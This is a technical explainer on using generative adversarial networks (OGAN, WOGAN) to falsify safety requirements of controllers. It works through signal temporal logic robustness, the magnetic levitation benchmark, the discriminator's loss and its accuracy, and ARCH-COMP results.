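# Generative adversarial networks as test generators for falsifying safety requirements of neural-network controllers

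## Background: testing a neural-network controller by searching for violations

A neural-network controller is a neural network that computes commands for a physical system, such as a motor current or a steering angle, from measurements of that system. One way to test such a controller is falsification, which means searching for an input that makes the controlled system violate a safety requirement. Many falsification tools search with general optimisation methods such as simulated annealing or genetic algorithms. Since 2021, a group at Åbo Akademi University in Turku, Finland, has worked on an alternative that trains two neural networks for the search. A generator proposes tests and a discriminator predicts how close each one will come to a violation, so the tester runs only the promising ones on the slow simulator. The design comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are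 best known for producing images. Its two best documented forms are the algorithms OGAN (online generative adversarial network) and WOGAN, which uses a later kind of GAN, the Wasserstein GAN.

The search uses only the controlled system's inputs and recorded behaviour, so it runs unchanged whether the controller is a neural network or a conventional program. Much of the published evidence comes from conventional controllers. A high success rate on a gearbox with ordinary shifting logic, for example, is only indirect evidence of how well the search works on neural networks.

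### A control loop with a neural network in it

Engineers call the physical process in a control loop the plant. Sensors report the plant's state to the controller, the controller computes a command, actuators apply it, and the cycle repeats from the resulting state. *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) illustrates the loop with adaptive cruise control, where the plant is a car following another car and the controller adjusts its speed to keep a safe distance. The traditional controller predicts the motion of both cars over a short horizon and computes a command from the prediction. In the neural version, a network trained by trial and error in simulation computes the command instead, and the rest of the loop is unchanged.

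Each command changes the next measurement, so errors can build up. A slightly wrong output may push the plant into a state that the training data hardly covered, where the network's next output is worse. Checking the network alone, one measurement at a time, would not reveal this, so falsification runs the whole loop.

A small but complete example is a neural-network controller that holds a magnet in the air. It appears in the falsification category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition between tools for testing and verifying control systems. The model is based on *Design NARMA-L2 Neural Controller in Simulink*, an example from MathWorks, the company that makes the simulation software Simulink. The magnet floats above an electromagnet and can move only up and down. The controller sets the current in the electromagnet, which holds the magnet up against gravity, while friction damps the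 motion.

The network is trained to predict where the magnet will be a few steps ahead, given its recent positions and the recent currents, rather than to choose the current directly. The prediction has the form f + g·u, where u is the current about to flow and the network computes f and g without using u. To bring the magnet to a reference position r, the controller sets f + g·u equal to r and solves for the current, u = (r − f)/g. If the network has learned f or g badly for some range of positions, the current will be wrong there, and the magnet will overshoot or settle in the wrong place.

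The tester chooses only the reference, which is the height at which the magnet should float as a function of time, and does not alter the current or the position measurement. In *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) specify that the reference lies between 1 and 3 and that a run lasts 40 time units. In the stricter of two input formats, the reference consists of exactly three constant pieces. If the pieces are equally long, each lasts about 13.3 time units, and a test is defined by three numbers. For example, the test (1.2, 2.8, 1.5) starts with a reference of 1.2, jumps to 2.8 a third of the way through and drops to 1.5 for the last third. The controller passes if, after each jump, the magnet soon settles close to the new reference and stays there for a moment.

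Of the seven physical models in the 2026 competition, only this one and a steam condenser have a neural network as the controller.

### Falsification and its one-sided guarantee

Falsification tools treat the controller and the plant as a single system under test. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2025) defines this system as a deterministic function from inputs to outputs. For the magnet, the function takes three numbers and returns a recording of the magnet's position over 40 time units. The function is a black box, so the tester has no formula to solve for inputs that violate the requirement and can only run the simulation on different inputs and observe the outputs.

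Every test requires a simulation, and Khandait and colleagues mention industrial models that need hours for a single run. A search therefore gets an execution budget, the maximum number of tests it may run on the system under test. The 2026 competition allowed 1,500 per attempt, which is too few to cover even the magnet's three reference values finely. A grid with a step of 0.01 has about 8.1 million points, and even a grid with a step of 0.2, which has only eleven values per piece, takes 1,331 tests. Another benchmark in the competition, a line of cars chasing each other under a conventional driving algorithm, takes forty numbers per test. A grid with just two values for each number would need about a trillion runs.

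A violation proves that the system has a fault, and because the system is deterministic, anyone can reproduce the violation by running the same test again. ARCH-COMP relies on this when it validates results. Participants submit the violating inputs, and the organisers use separate software to check that each input stays within the permitted ranges and that the requirement fails. Rounding can cause a valid test to be rejected. On a fuel-control benchmark with a conventional controller, the throttle angle had to stay below 61.2 degrees. The violating tests from a tool called ARIsTEO respected that limit, but the export to a file rounded some values up to exactly 61.2, and the validator rejected them.

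A violation proves that the system that ran, usually a simulation, breaks the requirement as written. It does not show whether the fault lies in the network, the simulated physics, or the requirement itself, which may set a response time that no controller could meet.

A search that finds no violation does not prove that the controller is safe. Peltomäki and Porres call falsification sound but not complete, meaning that the faults it reports are real but it can miss others. In the levitation benchmark, for example, one version of the requirement allows the magnet to be off by about 4 per cent of the reference instead of about 3, which makes violations rarer. In the 2026 results for the freer input format, which permits more jumps in the reference, random search found no violation of this version in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each. A tester with only those 15,000 simulations might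 well have declared the controller safe, but ForeSee, a tool that exploits the structure of the requirement, found a violation in nine attempts out of ten.

Formal verification aims to guarantee that a system meets a requirement, which falsification cannot do. A typical verifier computes a set that encloses every state the system could reach from any permitted input, then checks that the set contains no forbidden state. If the check succeeds, the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many permitted inputs. However, the verifier needs the equations of the plant and the weights of the network. The enclosing set also tends to grow looser with each pass through the control loop, and a set that is too loose overlaps the forbidden region even when the system is safe, making the check inconclusive. ARCH-COMP has a separate category for verifying neural-network controllers. Falsification requires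 much less information about the system. *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2022) points out that the tester only has to be able to run the system and record its inputs and outputs, without access to source code or design documents, and can do so at any stage of development.

### The ordinary GAN, and why testing cannot use it as it stands

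Generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, produce new samples that resemble a given collection, such as new pictures of faces that resemble a collection of photographs. The generator G takes a vector z of random numbers, drawn from a space called the latent space, and turns it into a sample G(z). The discriminator D takes a sample x, either a real one from the collection or one from the generator, and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is real.

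Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Take a batch of real samples and a batch of generated ones. Adjust the weights of D to raise the average of log D(x) over the real samples plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over the generated ones. This pushes D towards 1 on real samples and towards 0 on fakes.
2. Hold D fixed and adjust the weights of G to lower the second of those averages, so that D gives the fakes higher scores.

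The second step works because D is itself a neural network. The training procedure can compute how D's output changes with each component of a generated sample, and from that, how it changes with each weight of G. G therefore improves without ever receiving a real sample as input. Ideally, G's samples end up following the same distribution as the collection, and D can do no better than output one half everywhere.

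To generate tests this way, a GAN would train on a collection of violating tests, and the trained generator would then turn random numbers into new violations. But before testing starts, nobody has even one triple of reference heights that makes the magnet controller violate its requirement, let alone the thousands of examples on which GANs usually train. Porres, Rexha and Lafond (2021) add in *Online GANs for Automatic Performance Testing* that a tester who had such a collection could simply use it as the test suite.

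Finding violations by random search is slow. In *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for Online Test Generation for Cyber Physical Systems*, Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres (2022) generated roads to test the lane-keeping function of a simulated car, which was driven by the program that comes with the simulator. In two hours, random search tested about 338 roads on average, and the car failed on fewer than nine of them.

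OGAN and WOGAN get around this obstacle by learning from tests that did not violate any requirement. Even a passed test has a measurable distance from violation, and a few dozen random tests give a rough initial picture of where that distance is small. OGAN trains its discriminator to predict this distance instead of telling real from fake, as an ordinary discriminator does, and trains its generator to produce tests whose predicted distance is as low as possible. WOGAN uses a true GAN but trains it on a changing collection of tests that favours those closest to violation so far. Both are "online", meaning that they collect their training data while they test.

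### How the method developed

The first application was performance testing, with no controller involved. In 2021 Porres and colleagues searched 479,600 settings of a small computer board for those that made its processor draw at least 6 watts. To their knowledge, they were the first to use a GAN to generate tests. In May 2022 Peltomäki and Porres applied the same scheme to safety requirements, testing the conventional controller of a car's automatic transmission. WOGAN appeared the same month in the lane-keeping study by Peltomäki and colleagues, who worried that the earlier algorithm's generator could do well in training by repeatedly producing one good test. A 2023 preprint described OGAN in full, with experiments that included the levitation controller. Its final version, *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, appeared in the journal *Automated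 Software Engineering* in 2025. In *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024), Peltomäki and Porres describe WOGAN in full and restate the goal as training a generator that can keep supplying varied violations after the search has ended.

Both algorithms have also competed against other tools. Peltomäki and Porres report that WOGAN was among the top tools in two contests on testing a simulated self-driving car, in 2022 and 2023, and came first in a 2024 contest on drone flights. According to *ARCH-COMP 2024 Category Report* (Khandait, Formica and colleagues, 2024), OGAN took part in ARCH-COMP in 2023 and then dropped out. EXAMNET, a related tool from the same university, replaced it in 2024. Its central network takes a random test and changes it as little as possible while lowering the predicted distance from violation. EXAMNET did not take part in 2025, and no other GAN-based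 tool entered, according to *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). In 2026 the Åbo group returned with GLLMPro, which prompts a large language model with the requirement and the results so far to generate the next tests.

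## Turning a safety requirement into a number to minimise

OGAN and WOGAN learn from how far a passed test was from a violation, so the tester needs a rule that computes this distance from a recording. "After each jump, the magnet soon settles close to the new reference" is too vague, because "soon" and "close" have no numerical values. Testers write the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about signals over time, and software computes the distance from the formula and the recording. Maler and Nickovic introduced STL in 2004, according to the survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026).

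### Requirements in signal temporal logic

The smallest STL formula is a predicate, an inequality that is true or false at a single moment, such as speed < 120. "Not", "and" and "or" combine formulas as in ordinary logic. Most safety requirements also need these expressions:

- "Always from 0 to 20, A" means that A holds at every moment of the next 20 time units.
- "Eventually from 0 to 20, A" means that A holds at one or more moments of the next 20 time units.
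- "A implies B" means that if A holds, B holds too. It is shorthand for "not A, or B", so it is true whenever A is false.

The times in each operator count from the moment at which it is evaluated, so operators can be nested. "Always from 0 to 65, eventually from 0 to 30, A" means that at every moment of the first 65 time units, A holds at some point within the next 30. STL also has an "until" operator, for requirements such as "the brake stays on until the speed is zero".

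*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) states that most industrial requirements have the form "always, A implies B", where A is a trigger and B is the countermeasure that must follow. In the levitation requirement, the trigger is that the magnet is too far from the reference, and the countermeasure is that it soon settles.

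### Robustness: a margin instead of a verdict

A formula by itself gives only a yes or a no for each recording. Donzé and Maler (2010) object in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* that such a verdict treats a signal just above its limit the same as one far above it. For a search, losing this distinction matters most among the passed tests. If the first fifty random tests all pass, their identical verdicts don't help choose the next test.

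Robustness replaces the verdict with a number. It is positive if the recording satisfies the requirement and negative if the recording violates it, and its size is the margin. Software computes it from the inside of the formula outwards:

- For a predicate, robustness is the difference between the two sides. For speed < 120, it is 120 − speed.
- For "not A", it is the robustness of A with the sign reversed.
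- For "A and B", it is the smaller of the two robustness values, since the weaker part fails first.
- For "A or B", it is the larger of the two, since both parts must fail before the whole does.
- For "A implies B", it is the larger of B's robustness and minus A's robustness, which follows from "not A, or B".
- For "always", it is the minimum over the interval.
- For "eventually", it is the maximum over the interval.

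*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives an example using a simulated car with a conventional automatic transmission. The requirement is "always from 0 to 20, speed < 120" (strictly, exactly 120 is also allowed). In one test, the driver holds full throttle at first and then releases it. The speed peaks at about 119.6 within the first 20 seconds, so the robustness is +0.42. The car passes 120 shortly after the interval ends, which does not violate the requirement. In the other test, the driver holds full throttle throughout and the speed reaches about 120.2 at 20 seconds, which is a violation with a robustness of −0.21.

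Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, define robustness independently of the search, as the largest disturbance a signal can tolerate before the verdict changes. They prove that the step-by-step rules never overstate this disturbance, but the rules can understate it. For example, every speed satisfies the requirement "speed < 60 or speed > 50", so no disturbance could cause a violation. At a speed of 55, however, the rules give only 5, the maximum of 60 − 55 and 55 − 50.

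OGAN uses the minimum and maximum rules, which are the most common choice in testing and monitoring according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026). Under these rules, the robustness value depends on a single moment, so a car that reaches 119 once and a car that drives at 119 for the whole 20 seconds both get a robustness of 1. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues mention alternatives that replace the minimum and maximum with smooth averages.

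The rules also measure margins in the signals' values but not in time. Donzé and Maler compare a signal that stays high for most of an "eventually" interval with one that rises to the same height just before the deadline. Both get the same robustness, although a slight delay would make the second fail. Donzé and Maler define a separate time robustness, which measures how far events can shift before the verdict changes.

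Robustness is easier for a network to predict when similar tests have similar values. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that if a recording changes by a small amount at every moment, its robustness changes by at most a fixed multiple of that amount. However, a small change to the test may still cause a large change in the recording. For example, pressing the throttle slightly harder may trigger a gear change that alters the rest of the run.

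### The levitation requirement worked through

Let P be the position of the magnet and R the reference. Peltomäki and Porres write the requirement as follows, where β is a constant that sets how strict it is:

always from 1 to 37: ( |P − R| > 0.005 + β·|R| implies eventually from 0 to 2: always from 0 to 1: |P − R| < 0.005 + β·|R| )

The permitted error is 0.005 + β·|R|. Whenever the magnet is further than this from the reference, it must come within the permitted error in the next two time units and then stay there for one full time unit. The check starts one time unit into the run and stops at 37, since a check at 37 covers the three time units up to the end of the simulation at 40.

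The permitted error grows with the reference:

| Reference | Permitted error, β = 0.03 | Permitted error, β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.065 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0.095 | 0.125 |

To compute the robustness, let m(t) be the permitted error at time t minus the actual error, so that m(t) is positive while the magnet is close enough. The trigger, "the error is too large", has robustness −m(t). The rule for "implies" reverses that sign, so the formula inside the outer "always" has the value

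max( m(t), best(t) ),

where best(t) comes from the settling condition. For each window of one time unit that begins between t and t + 2, take the smallest m in the window. Then best(t) is the largest of these minima, which is the margin in the calmest window. The robustness of the whole run is the smallest value of max( m(t), best(t) ) for t between 1 and 37.

Suppose that the reference jumps from 1.2 to 2 while the magnet is still at 1.2, giving an error of 0.8. The magnet then swings around its new height, with a largest error of 0.075 in the calmest of the permitted windows, and follows the reference almost perfectly for the rest of the run. With β = 0.03, m at the jump is 0.065 − 0.8 = −0.735 and best is 0.065 − 0.075 = −0.010. The larger of the two, −0.010, is also the robustness of the run, so the run narrowly violates the requirement. With β = 0.04, the same run gives −0.715 and +0.010,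 so its robustness is +0.010 and it passes.

Raising β from 0.03 to 0.04 adds 0.01 times the reference to m at every moment. The reference lies between 1 and 3, so m rises by between 0.01 and 0.03. Taking minima and maxima preserves these bounds, so the robustness of every run also rises by between 0.01 and 0.03. Every test that violates the looser requirement (β = 0.04) therefore also violates the stricter one (β = 0.03). A test that violates the stricter requirement by less than 0.01 always satisfies the looser one, and a test that violates it by between 0.01 and 0.03 may do so.

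Raising β from 0.03 to 0.04 removes most of the violations that are easy to find. Khandait and colleagues report that random search found a violation for β = 0.03 in all ten attempts, after about 39 simulations on average, but never found one for β = 0.04 in the 2026 competition's freer input format. ForeSee's successful attempts took about 73 simulations on average for β = 0.03 and about 326 for β = 0.04.

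### Signals with different units

In the levitation requirement, every quantity is a height. Many other requirements mix units, so the minimum and maximum compare numbers that have no common scale. Zhang and colleagues call this the scale problem. Their example is a car that must always be faster than 20 km/h when its engine runs above 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). The formula inside "always" is equivalent to "rpm ≤ 4000 or speed > 20", and its robustness is the larger of 4000 − rpm and speed − 20.

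At 2,000 rpm and 30 km/h, the two parts are 2,000 and 10, so the robustness is 2,000. If the car slows to a standstill, the second part falls to −20 but the robustness is still 2,000. The robustness therefore gives the search no information about the speed until the engine is within a few rpm of its threshold. If the tester counts revolutions per hour instead, the first part becomes 120,000 and the engine must be even closer to its threshold before the speed has an effect. The change of units does not alter whether a test passes or fails, but it can slow the search. One requirement can similarly mask another when a tester joins several with "and".

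OGAN's networks also need robustness on a fixed scale from 0 to 1, because neural networks generally learn faster from normalised data. The obvious way to get there is to divide by the largest value that any part of the formula can take. Peltomäki and Porres show with another car example why this goes wrong. The requirement is:

(always from 0 to 10: speed < 50) or (eventually from 0 to 30: rpm > 2700)

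The speed is assumed to lie between 0 and 120, and the engine speed between 0 and 4,800 rpm. The robustness of speed < 50 therefore ranges from −70 to 50, and that of rpm > 2700 from −2,700 to 2,100. In a run where the speed peaks at 5 during the first 10 time units and the engine speed peaks at 1,000 rpm, the speed part has robustness 50 − 5 = 45 and the engine part has 1,000 − 2,700 = −1,700. The requirement's robustness is the larger value, 45, which is positive, so the run satisfies the requirement. Dividing 45 by 2,100, the largest value either part can take, gives about 0.02. On a scale where 0 is a violation, this test looks close to a violation, although the car would have to go ten times as fast to break the speed limit.

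Peltomäki and Porres call this formula a conjunction ("and"), but it is a disjunction ("or"), and their calculation correctly takes the larger of the two values. A disjunction is violated only when both parts fail. In this run the engine part fails because the engine never exceeded 2,700 rpm, so only the speed part keeps the requirement satisfied. The run's distance from violation is therefore the speed part's distance from failing. If the formula were a conjunction, the smaller value would count, and the run would be a violation with robustness −1,700.

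### Scaled robustness and the effective range

Their remedy is to divide the robustness by the range of whichever part of the formula determined it, which they call the effective range. This range is computed alongside the robustness. The tester states a lowest and a highest value for every signal, and these give a range for each predicate. For X ≥ Y, the range is from the lowest X minus the highest Y to the highest X minus the lowest Y. Negating a formula reverses the signs of both ends of its range and swaps them. Wherever a rule takes a minimum or a maximum, the formula's range is that of the part that supplied the value.

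Scaled robustness is then 0 if the robustness is 0 or negative. Otherwise it is the robustness divided by the upper end of the effective range. In the car example, the maximum came from the speed part, whose range is −70 to 50, so the scaled robustness is 45/50 = 0.9. This correctly places the test far from a violation.

Scaling can also change which of two tests looks closer to a violation. Suppose that in a second run the speed peaks at 60 in the first 10 time units and the engine speed peaks at 2,800 rpm. The speed part fails, with a robustness of −10, and the engine part holds by 100. By raw robustness, this run (100) is further from violation than the first run (45). By scaled robustness, it is closer, at 100/2100, or about 0.05, against 0.9 for the first run. The scaled ranking is more sensible, because a peak engine speed 100 rpm lower would have produced a violation.

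The effective range does not remove the scale problem entirely, because the deciding part is still chosen by comparing raw numbers. If the peak engine speed in the first run, where the peak speed is 5, is raised to 2,744 rpm, the engine part becomes 44. The speed part is still larger, at 45, so the scaled robustness is 0.9. At 2,746 rpm the engine part is 46 and becomes the deciding part, so the scaled robustness drops to 46/2100, about 0.02. A change of 2 rpm makes a test that looked safe appear to be a near miss, even though the car is still far below its speed limit. Scaling each part by its own range before taking the maximum would give 0.9 in both cases. Zhang and colleagues instead avoid the comparison by having the search concentrate on one part of the formula at a time.

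For the levitation requirement, all the parts share one scale, so this jump cannot occur. Peltomäki and Porres assume that the position lies between 0 and 4. With β = 0.04, the margin m is at most 0.125, which is the error permitted at reference 3 when the actual error is zero. The run that passed with robustness 0.010 therefore gets a scaled robustness of 0.010/0.125 = 0.08. On this scale, however, low references look closer to violation partly because the requirement is tighter there, whether or not the controller performs worse. With β = 0.03, the largest possible margin is 0.095, but at reference 1 even a perfect controller has a margin of only 0.035. Any test that holds the reference at 1 for one of its three pieces scores at most 0.035/0.095, or about 0.37.

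Setting all violations to 0 discards their severity. A test in which the magnet exceeds the permitted error by 0.01 gets the same value as one in which it exceeds it by 0.5, so training a network on scaled robustness does not favour the second. This matters little for OGAN, since one violation of any size ends the search. It also suits WOGAN, for which Peltomäki and Porres use the same scaled robustness, because the ideal WOGAN generator would produce all violating tests equally often. A tester who wants the worst violation would need a different number, and can still compute the raw robustness from the recordings.

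A robustness of exactly 0 also counts as a violation under this definition, although *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* treats it as inconclusive. Peltomäki and Porres argue that this hardly matters for continuous signals such as speed, since the slightest disturbance could cause a real violation. With counts, however, a permitted value can be classed as a violation. One of their benchmarks, a pacemaker with a simple conventional controller, must deliver at most 15 paces in 10 seconds. Exactly 15 paces are permitted, but the robustness is 15 − 15 = 0. They suggest replacing such a 0 with a small number of the correct sign. Robustness based on counts also has few distinct values, which gives a network less to learn from.

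### Tests as vectors with entries from −1 to 1

The networks need the tests on a fixed scale too. OGAN divides each input signal into pieces of equal length and holds it constant within each piece, so a signal with D pieces is a list of D numbers. If the signal may range from A to B, OGAN converts each value x to

v = (2x − A − B) / (B − A),

which maps A to −1, the midpoint to 0 and B to 1. For the magnet, A = 1 and B = 3, so the formula reduces to v = x − 2. The test with references 1.2, 2.8 and 1.5 becomes the vector (−0.8, 0.8, −0.5). To run a vector that the generator has produced, OGAN reverses the conversion and passes the resulting signal to the simulator.

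If a system has several inputs, OGAN joins their lists end to end. The car with the automatic transmission has a throttle from 0 to 100 and a brake from 0 to 325. Each input has six five-second pieces, so a test has twelve entries. A throttle of 75 becomes 0.5 and a released brake becomes −1. A test can also describe a starting state instead of a signal. In a benchmark where a conventional controller keeps an F-16 fighter jet from hitting the ground, the three entries are the jet's initial roll, pitch and yaw.

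The encoding limits which failures the search can find. With three equal pieces, no test can make the magnet's reference jump twice within five time units, even if that would make the controller fail. More pieces allow more kinds of test but add dimensions to the search. Nenzi (2022), in the lecture slides *Cyber-Physical Systems*, notes that linear or polynomial pieces can approximate any continuous input as closely as desired. If a violating input exists, some finite number of pieces is therefore enough to represent one, but the tester does not know that number in advance.

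OGAN cannot start without the input ranges because the conversion depends on them. In the main levitation benchmark, the vector (−1, 1, −1) means references of 1, 3 and 1. In another version, where the reference may vary only between 1.95 and 2.05, it means 1.95, 2.05 and 1.95. OGAN will miss violations outside a range that is too narrow, and may report violations that could never occur in use if the range is too wide.

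Scaled robustness also needs the ranges of the outputs, which are harder to know because the tester sees the outputs only by running the simulation. For the line of chasing cars, Peltomäki and Porres chose the position ranges by experiment. A poor guess distorts the scale. If a tester gave the engine's maximum as 48,000 rpm instead of 4,800, the upper end of the range for rpm > 2700 would be 45,300 instead of 2,100, and every test whose score came from that condition would score below 0.05. If the guess were too low, some tests would score above 1, which OGAN's discriminator cannot output.

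## The discriminator as a predictor of robustness

OGAN's discriminator is a small neural network that takes a test vector and estimates the robustness, scaled from 0 to 1, that a simulation of that test would give. This is a regression problem, in which a function is fitted to pairs of inputs and measured outputs so that it can estimate the output for new inputs. A training pair for the levitation controller might consist of the vector (−0.8, 0.8, −0.5), which stands for references of 1.2, 2.8 and 1.5, and a score of 0.08 from the simulation.

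OGAN uses these estimates both to choose which tests to run and to train the generator. The training is possible because, as in an ordinary GAN, software can compute how the estimate changes with each entry of the test.

### How it differs from an ordinary GAN discriminator

Peltomäki and Porres kept the word "discriminator" because GANs inspired their design, but they state in a footnote that it "does not play the same role" as in a GAN. An ordinary discriminator judges whether a sample is real, and the correct answer depends on where the sample came from. Two identical samples can therefore have different labels if one is from the collection of real samples and the other is from the generator.

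In OGAN, the correct prediction for a test depends only on the system under test. The system is deterministic, so a test that scores 0.08 keeps that score throughout the search, whether random search or the generator proposed it. The generator influences the discriminator only by supplying some of the tests that OGAN runs and adds to the training data. A more accurate discriminator helps the generator, so the two networks are not opponents.

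OGAN therefore has less in common with image-producing GANs than its name suggests. In their 2022 paper, Peltomäki and Porres describe it as an instance of the older idea of studying a system through a surrogate model, a learned approximation that takes little compute to run, and refining the surrogate as results come in. WOGAN performs the same regression with a network called the analyzer, and has a separate critic that fills the discriminator's usual role in a GAN.

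### The network and its training

For systems whose input is a signal, the discriminator begins with two convolutional layers, which slide small filters along the test vector. OGAN's filters are two entries wide, so in the first layer each one computes a weighted sum of a piece of the signal and the piece after it. Training determines the weights. A filter with weights −1 and 1, for example, would measure the jumps in the magnet's reference, which are 1.6 and −1.3 for the vector (−0.8, 0.8, −0.5). Each layer has 16 filters, followed by an activation function that leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. Pooling then keeps the larger of each pair of neighbouring values.

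The results feed 128 hidden units and then a single output, which a sigmoid function maps to a value between 0 and 1. The hidden units have no activation function, so the network could represent the same functions without them. For the F-16 benchmark, whose three inputs are angles rather than a signal, Peltomäki and Porres use a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 128 units.

OGAN uses small networks because a search with a budget of 300 or 1,500 tests produces little training data. Even so, the networks were observed to be large enough to overfit 300 tests, meaning that they could fit those tests closely but predict others badly. OGAN has no specific safeguard against this.

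In each training round, the discriminator makes 15 passes over all tests run so far. Each pass treats the tests as a single batch and updates the weights once. In the published pseudocode, each round starts from fresh random weights. The learning rate, which controls the size of an update, is 0.005, fifty times the generator's. Peltomäki and Porres chose this pair of rates from eight candidate values because it performed best overall on their benchmarks. They used the same settings for every benchmark, but the settings are not independent of the benchmarks later used to evaluate OGAN.

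### A loss that gives more weight to errors near 0

Training lowers a loss, which measures prediction error. For regression, the loss is usually the squared error, which is 0.01 both for predicting 0.1 when the truth is 0 and for predicting 0.6 when the truth is 0.5. The first mistake matters more to the search. A violating test with a predicted score of 0.1 may rank behind several tests that only come close to a violation, and OGAN would run one of those instead. The second mistake rarely matters, because OGAN is unlikely to run a test with either score while it has better candidates.

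Peltomäki and Porres therefore stretch the scale near its ends before they compare prediction and truth. With ŷ for the prediction and y for the truth, the main term of their loss is

(F(ŷ) − F(y))², where F(x) = logit(0.98x + 0.01) and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The logit is infinite at 0 and 1. The constants 0.98 and 0.01 keep its argument between 0.01 and 0.99, so F ranges from about −4.60 to 4.60.

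If the true value is 0 and the prediction is 0.1, then F(0) = ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −4.60 and F(0.1) = ln(0.108/0.892) ≈ −2.11, a difference of about 2.48, whose square is about 6.2. If the true value is 0.5 and the prediction is 0.6, then F(0.5) = 0 and F(0.6) = ln(0.598/0.402) ≈ 0.40, and the squared difference is about 0.16. The same error of 0.1 therefore produces a loss about 39 times as large at the violating end of the scale as in the middle.

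| Truth | Prediction | Squared error | Main term of OGAN's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 6.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 6.2 |

The last row shows that the loss is just as strict at the safe end. Peltomäki and Porres want the discriminator to predict "large" for large values and "small" for small ones, and accept rough predictions in between. But telling 0.9 from 1 does little to help find violations, so stretching only the lower end would suit the search better.

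The full loss has a second term, λ·(F(1/2 − (ŷ − y)/2) − F(1/2))² with λ = 0.001. F increases over the whole range, so the main term is zero only when the prediction is exactly right, and it reaches its largest value, about 84, when the prediction is 0 and the truth is 1. Peltomäki and Porres added the second term because they mistakenly thought the symmetry of F about 1/2 might allow the main term to be small when the prediction is near 0 and the truth near 1. The second term does no harm, since it never exceeds about 0.02.

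### How accurate the trained discriminators were

To measure accuracy, Peltomäki and Porres took the final discriminators from 50 independent searches on each benchmark. Each search stopped at the first violation or after 300 tests, the first 75 of which were random.

They checked the predictions on a separate, balanced set of tests. For each benchmark, they ran 10,000 random tests, noted the highest scaled robustness M and divided the range from 0 to M into ten equal intervals. The validation set contains 25 tests from every interval that contained any tests. Without this balancing, a network could get a low average error by always predicting the most common value. They measured accuracy by the mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual robustness.

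On the levitation controller, the mean absolute error was 0.24 for the stricter requirement (β = 0.03) and 0.26 for the looser one (β = 0.04). A variant that spread its initial tests more evenly over the input ranges did no better, with errors of 0.26 and 0.27. These errors are very large, given that a network that ignores its input and always outputs M/2 has an average error of about M/4 if all ten intervals contain tests. Since M cannot exceed 1, that is at most about 0.25.

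Peltomäki and Porres conclude that the discriminators are not accurate over the whole input space but model the low-robustness regions well enough to guide the search. They also inspected several discriminators by hand and found that their predictions often covered a much narrower range than 0 to 1. Such a network can have a large error and still rank tests correctly. Suppose it predicts 0.4 + 0.2y whenever the true value is y. Its predictions all lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and its mean absolute error on an evenly spread set is about 0.2, not much better than a constant guess. However, the test with the lowest prediction also has the lowest true robustness. OGAN gradually raises the highest prediction it will accept, so the search can continue even if the discriminator never outputs a value near 0.

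The mean absolute error cannot distinguish this useful kind of network from one that has learned nothing. It is also a poor guide to success across benchmarks, as these results for a budget of 300 tests show:

| Benchmark | Controller | Mean absolute error | OGAN's falsification rate | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levitation, β = 0.03 | neural network | 0.24 | 98% | 86% |
| Levitation, β = 0.04 | neural network | 0.26 | 24% | 0% |
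| Automatic transmission, speed below 50 for 8 seconds at low engine speed | conventional | 0.29 | 100% | 16% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | conventional | 0.05 | 36% | 0% |
| Chasing cars, hardest requirement | conventional | 0.00 | 0% | 0% |

The discriminators for the chasing cars have the smallest error, but they never led to a violation. Their error is small only because M is 0.008 there, so a network that always predicts almost 0 would also have a small error. OGAN found a violation in every search on the transmission, although the discriminators there have the largest error in the table.

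The main evidence for the authors' conclusion is that OGAN beats random search. On the looser levitation requirement, OGAN found a violation in 12 of 50 searches and random search in none, although both began with the same 75 random tests. On the stricter requirement, the two methods did not clearly differ in how quickly they found violations (p = 0.61), so that benchmark provides little evidence about the discriminator.

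A better success rate could also come from a bias in the generator rather than from good predictions. Peltomäki and Porres observed this in 2022 on the automatic transmission. A newly trained generator tends to produce values near the middle of each allowed range, so the throttle and brake signals are almost constant, and such signals easily violate the requirements tested there. OGAN needed 22.8 tests on average, and the first 20 were random, so a discriminator trained on those 20 tests is unlikely to be the main reason for the success.

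That explanation is less plausible for the levitation controller, which has to follow changes in the reference. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) found that the violating inputs from their method changed the reference so often that the magnet never had time to settle. A nearly constant reference in the middle of the range would be an easy test.

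Another experiment by Peltomäki and Porres, in which they trained the discriminator only on random tests and not on the generator's, gives more direct support. On the looser levitation requirement, this variant also succeeded in 24% of searches. Random search found no violation in 50 searches, so the discriminators had probably learned from passed tests alone, yet their predictions still led to violations. The comparison favours the variant somewhat, because it ran one random and one generated test at each step and counted the pair as a single execution. With the more evenly spread random tests, its success rate was 10%, against 20% for normal OGAN.

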